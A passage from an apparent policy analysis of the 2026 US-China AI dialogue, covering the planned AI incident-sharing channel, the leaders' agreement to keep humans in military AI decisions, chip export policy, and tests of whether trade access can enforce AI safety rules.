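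In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular exchange on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the American announcement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which also promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The planned channel for sharing AI incidents will take more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then both must agree on which ones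 to share, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported an agreement on safety guardrails (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but that claim needs confirmation from the governments.

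The published statements include no penalty for breaking these commitments. The American chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, but neither government publicly offered to change chip policy in return for AI safety measures. That week Trump suggested that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, a condition China could meet by waiting.

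The dialogue could still help each government understand what the other fears, and the two are unlikely to agree on penalties until they agree on what counts as an incident. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

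### Evidence that market access can bind a leading AI state

The clearest evidence of enough leverage would be the United States or China changing course on something it badly wanted to do. For example, China might delay a large training run or admit inspectors in return for chips, then lose the chips when it stopped complying. If it resumed complying to get them back, that would be strong evidence that access to chips had made the difference. A promise to keep humans in charge of major military decisions would be much weaker evidence, because both armies may have planned to do that anyway.

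A useful test of trade leverage over the United States would be for a group of importing countries to restrict a leading American model until its developer met a published safety standard. If the developer changed the model everywhere, including at home, foreign customers would have influenced how an American company builds AI. If it released a safer version only in those countries, they would have protected their own markets without binding the United States. The result would also depend on whether Washington won an exemption by threatening retaliation, as it did with the global minimum tax.

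Researchers would have to study the members as well as the target. They would need to see a member such as the Netherlands or South Korea withhold sales for a year or more, at a cost to its own companies, because a country had broken an agreed safety rule. A restriction on China that the United States already wanted for military reasons would not show that members will do this, since each member could have its own reasons for the embargo.

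Other findings would count against using trade access to enforce rules on advanced AI. If Chinese companies trained their best models mainly on Chinese chips and stayed as close to American companies as they are now, losing foreign chips would be too small a penalty. The same would be true if open-weight models remained only a few months behind closed ones on the abilities that worry governments most.
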